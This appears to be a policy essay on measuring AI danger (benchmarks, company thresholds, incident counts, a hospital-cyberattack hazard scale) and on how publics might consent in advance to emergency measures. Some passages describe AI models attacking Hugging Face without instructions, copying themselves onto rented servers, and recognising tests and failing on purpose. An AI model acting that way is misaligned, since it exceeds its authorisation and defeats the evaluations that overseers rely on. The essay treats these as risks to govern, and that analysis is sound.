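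The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a single ability and each test a difficulty, using the numbers that best fit all the scores. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast relied partly on an index of this kind. The points have no natural unit, so a non-expert can conclude from a ten-point rise only that models got better. The index also averages over many subjects, so a sudden jump in hacking ability might barely change it.

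OpenAI's figures relate more directly to a specific danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated the share of research tasks from staff that its agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

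These figures depend on which tasks staff choose to give the agents. The success rate could stay flat while the agents improve a great deal if researchers respond by giving them harder work, or it could rise without any improvement if researchers learn to give them only what they do well. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a sample of the tasks, but for now outsiders have to take the percentage on trust. Brundage (2026) describes the general problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

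A public test avoids that problem, but models may soon reach its maximum score. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A danger scale based on this test would have gone from the bottom to the top in eight months and could not have registered further improvement.

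The 100% also came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. If a law had required stronger safeguards at 90%, lawyers could have argued over whether Astra had reached it, because the score depended on the software around the model. The puzzles do not measure danger, but models could reach the top score just as quickly on a fixed set of hacking or virology questions, so a scale that relies on such a test needs a plan for replacing it.

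### Thresholds that companies set

Of these indicators, only company thresholds specify a particular harm and commit someone to act. In the 12 policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the protections required once a model reaches a threshold include guarding its weights against theft and restricting who can use it.

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses its own "capability levels". In biology, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", while Anthropic asks whether they "significantly help". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) found that companies test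 such commitments with different tasks, criteria and reporting methods, which prevents meaningful comparison. The public therefore cannot tell whether a model just below one company's threshold is safer than a model just above another's.

OpenAI has placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

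### What "threshold reached" means in biology

The biological thresholds first took effect in mid-2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that May, and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology. Both companies described these steps as precautions, because they had not shown that the models would enable a novice to make a weapon.

That same summer, Hong and colleagues ran a direct test, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically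 significant.

Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few to show that AI makes no difference or that the companies raised a false alarm. A rough 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about one-fifth of the unaided rate to almost three times that rate.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer a better way to read such a result. They define "harmful capability uplift" as the ratio

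U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

and want researchers to decide in advance how large an uplift would worry them. A trial that finds no significant difference should then test whether it can rule that uplift out. Their example of a worrying uplift is fivefold. Hong's trial is decent evidence against an effect that large, at least for these novices and these models, but it cannot exclude a doubling.

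Ruling out smaller effects would take a much larger and more expensive trial. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, a trial with a 95% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 525 people in each group, nearly seven times as many as Hong's. By the time anyone had recruited and trained them, the models would be out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running large trials occasionally and using cheaper test scores to estimate the uplift from models released in between. This seems sensible, but the link between scores and uplift might not hold for a new kind of model.

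The companies were probably right to add protections in 2025, since the protections were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. But "threshold reached" described the danger poorly to outsiders, because it meant only that the companies could not rule the danger out. A public indicator should make this clear, for example by marking each rating "shown" or "not ruled out".

### Counting incidents

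Two public counts record things that have already gone wrong. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit and editors check. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from that database for 2024, about 56% more than in 2023.

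Incident counts are the easiest indicators to check, because anyone can open an entry and read the news stories behind it. They are much less useful as a measure of danger. If the number of AI users doubles and incidents rise by 50%, AI has become safer per user, although the headlines would be about the increase. The counts also don't reflect severity, since a fake photograph and the attack on Hugging Face can each count as one incident.

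Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, summarises an OECD paper on the monitor's data. Coverage of fake media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and jobs has grown, but the attention newspapers give each subject varies a lot over time. Xavier concludes that news reports can give early warning of what will concern the public, but are not a complete measure of harm. Journalists also cannot report what they have not heard about, so a count based on news would have missed the Australian Medicare breach for months.

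Official reporting could fill the gap, but most countries do not have it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available through August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's protection against AI.

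### Experts' overall judgements

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough of the composite judgements. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and its writers had full control over the contents. The report gives no score or danger level and, by design, makes no specific policy recommendations, so no action is tied to its findings. A determined reader can look up the references for those findings. But an annual report goes out of date quickly, and the 2026 edition came out five months before the Hugging Face attack, so it could not cover it.

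The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has independent experts give AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition, and a newer edition followed in the summer of 2026. The public can understand letter grades immediately, but these grades measure a company's conduct rather than the danger of its models, so a careful company with a very dangerous model could score higher than a careless company with a harmless one. The institute also campaigns for regulation. On 4 December 2026 it published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal to ban the most dangerous systems outright. This campaigning doesn't make the grades wrong, but a company with a bad grade can easily use it to call the index biased.

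Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform rates models from 15 Chinese and Western developers for cyberattacks, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which is based on measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, and combines the two into a Risk Index. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risk, 17% for chemical risk and 50% for loss of control.

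OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low on that index, although their developers were the ones invoking biological thresholds at the time. Both ratings make sense, because the companies assessed what a model could do, while Concordia also gave credit for its safeguards. But safeguards can fail, and developers sometimes switch them off for testing. An index that combines capability and safety into one number will make a very capable model look low-risk until that happens.

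The business school IMD runs an AI Safety Clock, on which midnight stands for uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and stood at 20 a year later. IMD considers how sophisticated AI is, how autonomously it works and how far it can act in the physical world. As with the Doomsday Clock, nobody can check its reading.

| Indicator | Does it track danger? | Can an outsider check it? | Does anything follow? |
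|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Partly; harmless ability raises them too | Partly, by testing models on sale | No |
| OpenAI's research figures | Partly, for AI that speeds up AI research | No | No |
| Company thresholds | Yes in intention, but "reached" may mean "not ruled out" | Rarely | Yes, under the company's own rules |
| Incident counts | Only after the event, and growing use inflates them | Yes | No |
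| AI Safety Index | Indirectly, through companies' conduct | Mostly | Only embarrassment |
| Concordia's Risk Index | Partly; good safeguards can hide ability | Mostly, by repeating the tests | No |
| AI Safety Clock | Nobody can tell | No | No |

Company thresholds are the only measures that lead to action, but they are among the hardest to check. This is not entirely accidental, since a company has little reason to commit to acting on a number that its critics can recalculate. The public can check incident counts, but nothing happens when they rise.

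Governments have not yet filled the gap. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an unpublished White House framework for how officials evaluate frontier AI, so citizens cannot compare any of these measures with the one officials use. China is more open in this respect. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, includes a public appendix on the principles for grading AI risks.

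### Artificial canaries

Most of these measures began with whatever was easy to test or count. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, start from the event people fear and work backwards to find early warning signs. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. The method has roughly five steps:

1. Choose the event to watch for. The two examples in the chapter are language models harming political systems and the arrival of high-level machine intelligence.
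2. Ask experts which milestones AI would have to pass on the way.
3. Have the experts draw these together as a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another if reaching the first makes the second possible or more likely.
4. Pick as canaries the milestones that come early, have many arrows leading out of them and would be observable if they happened.
5. Monitor the canaries, and use them as occasions for public debate and for decisions about how to govern the technology.

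In the hospital example, the feared event is an AI disabling a hospital without human help. In a hypothetical graph, the experts draw arrows from "keeps to a plan for a full day" to "finds unknown flaws", "moves from one machine to the next" and "covers its tracks", and from each of those to the attack. Keeping to a plan for a day is the obvious canary, because it comes first and the three other milestones depend on it. METR's time horizons would be a reasonable way to detect it.

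Non-experts can take part more easily than in most technical exercises, because they can say which events they fear and ask why any given arrow is there. The graph also shows why a dull-sounding test result should worry people, which a score alone does not.

The method depends on experts thinking of the right route. Agents that cooperate, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, could split a day-long attack into short jobs. No single agent would then have to follow a plan for that long, and the canary would give no warning. The remedy is to redraw the graph after every serious incident and to choose several canaries on different routes.

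### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, asks the US government to set AI hazard levels itself. It calls for accountability but names no author or sponsor. According to the proposal, AI has "no common measuring stick" and a handful of developers write their own.

Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether each model had the safeguards for its level.

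This would improve on every measure in the table. The government would set the levels, an independent party would check them, and each level would have consequences. Publishing the levels would also let people debate them before they applied to anything. The World Internet Conference likewise recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

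The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can weigh. Biosafety levels depend on how easily a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Scientists disagree about particular germs, but they have long experience with how germs behave.

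The danger of an AI model can't be measured by weight, as plutonium's can. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and weapons. Unlike plutonium, a model can also become more dangerous after it is rated. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for each answer. A rating therefore has to cover a model together with its tools, and examiners would have to repeat it whenever the tools changed.

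Six months may be enough time to write down levels, but probably not to invent the missing tests. Starting with one danger that already has reasonable tests would be more realistic.

### A five-level scale for one danger

Cyberattacks on hospitals are a good candidate, because testers can build replica networks and everyone understands why a disabled hospital matters. The sketch below rates what a model can do with its safeguards off, since criminals may bypass them. An independent body would do the testing, and the numbers are illustrative.

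| Level | Evidence | What follows | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No material help | A trial rules out that teams with the model break into replicas twice as often as teams without it | Retest when the model or its tools change | Needs hundreds of participants |
| 2. Helps attackers | Teams with the model succeed at least twice as often, or a trial cannot rule this out | The tester warns hospitals and software makers | Depends on how skilled the teams are |
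| 3. Attacks weak networks alone | The model breaks into at least half of 200 replicas of badly maintained networks | The developer must guard the weights and limit access | Replicas have no staff who might notice an attack |
| 4. Attacks strong networks alone | The same result on replicas of well-defended, up-to-date networks | No general release until outside testers fail to get past the safeguards | Testers may miss a way past the safeguards that criminals find |
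| 5. Beyond its developer's control | A level 4 model has broken into a real organisation without permission, or its weights are public | Emergency powers apply | Comes late, and may depend on someone admitting it |

Each rating would be marked "shown" or "not ruled out". A model that nobody has tested in a large enough trial would start at level 2, marked "not ruled out". That describes the situation in biology in 2025 better than "threshold reached" did.

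The scale needs 200 replicas because the 20 in the earlier examples are too few to classify models near the boundary reliably. A model that can break into 40% of such networks has about a 24% chance of getting into at least 10 of 20 by luck, and a model that can break into 60% has about a 13% chance of getting into fewer than 10. With 200 replicas, either error has a probability below 1%, as long as the networks differ from one another. Extra attempts on copies of the same network add very little information.

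Part of what level 5 describes has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems without instructions to target the company. If those models could also have passed the level 4 test, they would have been at level 5 in July, but someone would have had to run that test quickly to find out.

OpenAI describes Astra as able to exploit flaws across "many" well-protected systems, which suggests level 4. But OpenAI doesn't say what proportion of systems, so an independent body could report only "at least level 3" until it had tested the model on the replicas. If OpenAI refused access, the body would publish "unable to assess" and apply the rules for the highest level that any comparable model had reached.

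Models would not reach the top of the scale, as they did with ARC-AGI-3, as long as the testers rebuild the replicas each year to match what hospitals use. Some models' ratings could then fall because hospitals had fixed the flaws those models relied on. A danger scale should work this way, but the regulator would have to explain why an unchanged model's rating had fallen.

No redesign fully deals with a model that recognises the test. Testers could disguise the replicas as ordinary work, but a model that still recognised the test and failed on purpose could get the same rating as a harmless one.

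## How could the public agree to emergency measures in advance?

The hospital scale attaches a consequence to each level, but a regulator can impose those consequences only if the public or its representatives have given it the power. A crisis may leave no time to persuade people, so they would have to agree beforehand to a rule stating which evidence permits which measure, for how long and under whose review. Similarly, patients agree before an operation to what the surgeon may do if there are complications, because nobody can consult them under anaesthetic.

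Polls can't supply this kind of agreement. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to make time for safeguards. That result combines two measures and doesn't specify what evidence should start or end a pause.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, debate a question and recommend an answer. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist and leading advocate of these assemblies, cites an OECD count of nearly 600 cases (Landemore 2023).

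Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known success. Ninety-nine citizens, chaired by a judge, met over five weekends from November 2016 to April 2017 and heard campaigners from both sides. Of the members who voted, 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

France's climate convention ended less well. Its 150 members met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and his government weakened others. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that favours government by lottery, reports that more than 60% of the proposals were implemented, but the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Much of that gap probably depends on whether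 a weakened proposal counts as implemented.

Ireland had a referendum, whereas France had only a president's promise. An assembly on AI emergencies would therefore need a settled next step before it met, such as a vote in the legislature by a fixed date. A referendum also involves people outside the assembly. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to small, temporary groups like these and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people behave. This matters here because 150 members could come to understand the hospital tests perfectly while everyone else remained as uninformed as before.

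The Irish process took 18 months from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum. Taiwan moved faster in 2024, when fraudsters were using AI to fake celebrities in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to deliberate at tables of ten. A proposal advanced only if its supporter could convince the other nine people at the table. By Tang's account, 85% of the assembly backed measures such as making platforms liable for losses, and the legislature then passed a law. Agreement may be harder to reach on dangerous AI capabilities, because most Taiwanese had probably seen a scam advertisement but hardly anyone has seen a model break into a hospital's computers.

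Even a fast assembly should not try to diagnose an incident, because diagnosis needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes hazardous information (Xiyue, 2026). In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue would instead have citizens say how much risk society should bear, set the limits of emergency action beforehand, and judge afterwards whether officials respected them. This resembles Dewey's division of labour between citizens and experts.

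The people who brief a citizens' council can still influence its decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens who would choose constitutions for AI after three months of briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, though government and industry both have a large stake in the outcome. It would be fairer to let opposing sides choose witnesses, let members call others, and publish everything the members read.

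An organiser could also test for steering by running two assemblies with different briefers. With 150 members in each, their votes could easily differ by up to about 11 percentage points because of who happened to be selected. A gap of 30 points would be good evidence that the briefings had decided the result.

### Asking a billion people

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore worries that a global assembly would take too long and proposes consulting people through chatbots first. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. The companies would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions. If time allowed, national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly would amend or replace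 it.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, that AI models compress the diversity of people's values, and that a few companies would control the process. The result would not be legally binding, although it might gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

Emergency measures pose a further difficulty, because a company would be asking its own customers whether the government may switch off its product. Past consultations are not reassuring. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input, which funded ten teams, and thinks it achieved far less than the company's reach allowed. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticises companies for setting the agenda in such consultations and treating the results as advice. A mass consultation could find out what people fear and which losses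 they would tolerate, but it could not count as consent unless someone independent ran it.

### A witness that rivals would believe

One country's consent does not bind another, so Chinese developers could continue frontier training even if American voters agreed to halt it. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, see the same problem among companies, whose favourite argument against regulation is that China would win.

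They compare both races to a "stag hunt", a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that others will. The stag stands for a shared slowdown that makes AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead a company or country gets by continuing to race.

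Let *s* be the value of the shared slowdown and *h* the value of racing, and let slowing down while someone else races be worth nothing. If *P* is the chance that all the others hold, slowing down is the better choice when

P > h / s

Suppose s is 10 and h is 4, so a company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all its rivals will too. (These numbers are invented.) With four rivals, each independently 75% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the company races. If inspections raise its confidence in each rival to 90%, the chance rises to about 66% and the company slows down, even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody has been forced to do anything.

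Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance, which requires verification and a witness credible to all of them. They see the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators as a start on verification. But they think evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, so they want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

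The argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If a company would rather race alone while its rivals hold back, racing is its better choice whatever they do, and proof that they were holding back would only make racing more tempting. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the company that holds it. A company leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will disagree. Rival leaders therefore need convincing evidence of the danger as much as the public does, and a witness who confirms that others are holding back can't substitute for it.

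Citizens chosen by lottery would be hard to dismiss as agents of a competitor. But they would need technicians to read the companies' records, and a rival would ask who employed the technicians. The citizens might also fail to agree on anything precise. DemNext notes that the global assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, including one that governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement.

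It looks more promising for voters to agree to a conditional halt, which would apply only while inspectors confirm that named rivals have also stopped. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Anthropic's current safety policy already makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals, although the company did not wait for such measures before its six-week delay in November. An order against a single dangerous model needs no such condition, because it does some good whatever other countries do.

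### Powers that expire

Legislators can write the public's conditions into law before an emergency. Britain did so in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary law without asking Parliament first. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes a "triple lock" on this power: an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the measures must be necessary and urgent; and they must be appropriate and proportionate. Ministers must also declare that the measures respect human rights.

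Parliament has to approve the measures within seven days or they lapse. Even with approval they end after 30 days, but the Act expressly allows ministers to make new ones. In February 2004 MPs debated an amendment that would have limited successive measures to 90 days in total (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004)). The Act contains no such limit, so a government with a reliable majority could keep renewing its powers every month.

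The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy the same year, a "supermajoritarian escalator" in which each extension would need a larger majority than the one before.

| | Britain's Act | Ackerman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time before legislators must approve | Seven days | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting |
| What the first vote allows | Up to 30 days in total | Two or three months |
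| First extension | Simple majority, for 30 days | 60%, for two months |
| Second extension | Simple majority, for 30 days | 70%, for two months |
| Later extensions | Simple majority each time | 80% each time |

A party with 55% of the seats could renew the British powers indefinitely, but under Ackerman's rule it would need opposition votes within about three months. To make those votes meaningful, Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document.

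Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, after which governments detain people without the usual evidence and public fear gradually fades. In *This Is Not a War*, he returned to the danger of permanent damage to fundamental rights. A block on one AI model detains nobody, and the model may be just as dangerous a year later. Once renewal requires 80% of the vote, a company could get its model released by winning over only 21 of 100 senators. The escalator therefore suits a general halt, which burdens everyone and could become permanent through habit. An emergency order on a single model should temporarily block it until the ordinary safety rules can take over, perhaps with one extension.

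### Rehearsing the response

Public agreement to emergency measures does little good if officials can't carry them out. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and the government needs the legal power to make the cloud company act.

RAND, an American research organisation, argued in October 2025 for planning how to respond to loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues find that this plan covers one kind of crisis in depth and leaves out the rest. They prefer capability-based planning, where "capability" means something a government can do, such as cutting off a model's computing power. Planners start from many possible crises and work out which capabilities a government would need in each. The scenarios Mengesha and colleagues use cover loss of control, biology,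 cyberattacks and concentration of power. They vary the scenarios of each kind, for example by whether anyone intended the harm, so that planners don't prepare only for the one they favour.

The team has rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so its results are tentative. All but one of the 13 would usually need preparation before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of 12 independent steps works 90% of the time, the whole response works 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 99% per step, that rises to 89%.

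A government could find the weak steps in its emergency plan by rehearsing them. It could call a cloud company at night and time how long the right person takes to answer, or have a developer shut down a real model in front of witnesses. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, which would take little effort. Their method doesn't specify when to act, so it can complement a trigger but not replace one.

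### From a signal to an expired order

Suppose a citizens' assembly has debated AI attacks on hospitals, and the legislature has passed a rule based on its advice. A regulator may block a model's release for 30 days if an independent body finds that it breaks into at least half of 200 replicas of well-defended hospital networks, and that testers can get past its safeguards. (The rule and all the numbers below are invented.)

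| Day | What happens | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's own test breaks into 12 of 20 replicas, and it must report this within a day | Nothing yet |
| 1–6 | The independent body records 124 break-ins out of 200 and gets past the safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts | Nothing yet |
| 7 | The regulator blocks the release for 30 days | The order, these figures, the expiry date and a fingerprint of the full report |
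| By 14 | The legislature approves the order, or it lapses | The debate and each member's vote |
| 21 | The independent body publishes its evidence, apart from the attack methods | The test design, full results and any dissent |
| 37 | The order expires unless a simple majority extends it for 60 days | The debate and each member's vote |
| 97 | The extended order expires for good | Whether the model has met the ordinary safety rules |

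The measure takes effect a week after the signal, and people can examine the finding while the order is in force.

By day 37 the developer has strengthened the safeguards, and testers have failed to get past them in 300 attempts. The true success rate is probably below 1%, but criminals who try thousands of times might still get through. Legislators who want an extension can cite that risk, and their opponents can reply that hospitals have repaired most of the flaws. A citizen who has read the published evidence could follow the dispute and take either side.

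The legislature extends the order, the hospitals finish their repairs, and the model goes on sale after day 97. The regulator can issue a new order only if it has a new finding. Without that rule, it could restart the time limit whenever it liked.

The rule also restrains officials. If the independent body had recorded 92 break-ins instead of 124, the model would have fallen short of the trigger, and the regulator could not have used this power, however worried its staff were. People who accept the rule also accept the risk that a dangerous model will fall short of the trigger.

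### What a rule can miss

People can agree to an emergency measure without picturing every danger it might address, just as surgical patients consent without picturing every complication. The measure itself, such as losing a model for 30 days, is much easier to picture than the danger. A law can also describe harms without listing their causes. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act covers events that threaten loss of life or disrupt communications or health services, so an AI attack on hospitals could qualify even though the drafters probably weren't thinking of one.

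Citizens could still agree to an excellent rule for the wrong AI danger. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. The rule itself should therefore expire, perhaps after two years, so that a new assembly has to reconsider it in light of recent incidents.

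Triggers also invite manipulation. Developers may train models to score just below them, which the secret tests and multiple measures described earlier are meant to address. Officials may want the trigger to fire. To guard against a similar temptation, the Roman Republic let its chief magistrates, the consuls, appoint a dictator in a crisis but not appoint themselves. The term was six months and not renewable, and none of the roughly ninety dictators in three centuries overstayed it. An AI rule could separate the roles in the same way. A body with no power to issue emergency orders would decide whether the trigger had been met, and an official with no say in choosing that body would issue the order.

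A strict rule is of little use if officials can use a looser one instead. Britain has never used the emergency powers in its 2004 Act, even during COVID-19. The Cabinet Office explains that governments typically rely on laws for specific sectors. The Covid-19 Inquiry has since asked the government to consider using the Act as a stopgap early in an emergency. American officials could likewise avoid an inconvenient AI trigger by using export controls, which they used in June. The rule would have to bar officials from using other powers to block a model in the cases it covers.

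### When officials act first

Some emergencies won't fit any rule, or will leave officials hours rather than days to act. For example, a model might be copying itself onto rented servers. An official with no clear legal power might then tell the cloud company to switch off a whole data centre, which also holds a clinic's records and runs a small firm's payroll.

The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have suggested that officials who break the law in an emergency should admit it openly and risk punishment unless the public approves afterwards. Judges would then not have to excuse them by stretching the law, which would set a precedent. Ackerman objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up panic to win approval. This objection is serious for AI, because officials may hold nearly all the evidence and could show the public only the frightening parts.

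Acting first still seems defensible when waiting could make the harm irreversible and officials can undo the measure. The official in the example should switch the servers off but not erase them. The shutdown should also expire within a week unless legislators approve it, since a week is the longest that either Britain's Act or Ackerman would normally allow without that approval.

The official should write down, within hours, what they knew, who told them, how likely they thought the danger was, which milder steps they rejected and who disagreed. The official should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that document the same day.

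A review should then begin automatically, led by a committee the opposition controls. The committee should judge the decision on what the official could have known at the time, since a successful shutdown may leave no harm to show that it was needed. Xiyue would give the question of legitimacy to a citizens' assembly, which could compare the official's conduct with limits citizens had set earlier. If the evidence is too secret for the assembly to see, security-cleared legislators from both parties could read it and publish any dissent.

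Ackerman would fully compensate innocent people whom the state detains in an emergency. The clinic and the payroll firm have a similar claim whether or not the danger was real, because they bore a loss for everyone's benefit. The developer's claim is weaker. If its model was escaping, compensation would reward carelessness, but if officials misread the evidence, the developer should be compensated for the interruption. The money should come from a general fund or a levy on AI companies, because officials who expect their own agency to pay may hesitate too long. An official who can't produce the record at the end of the week should lose both the order and any legal protection for having acted in good faith.
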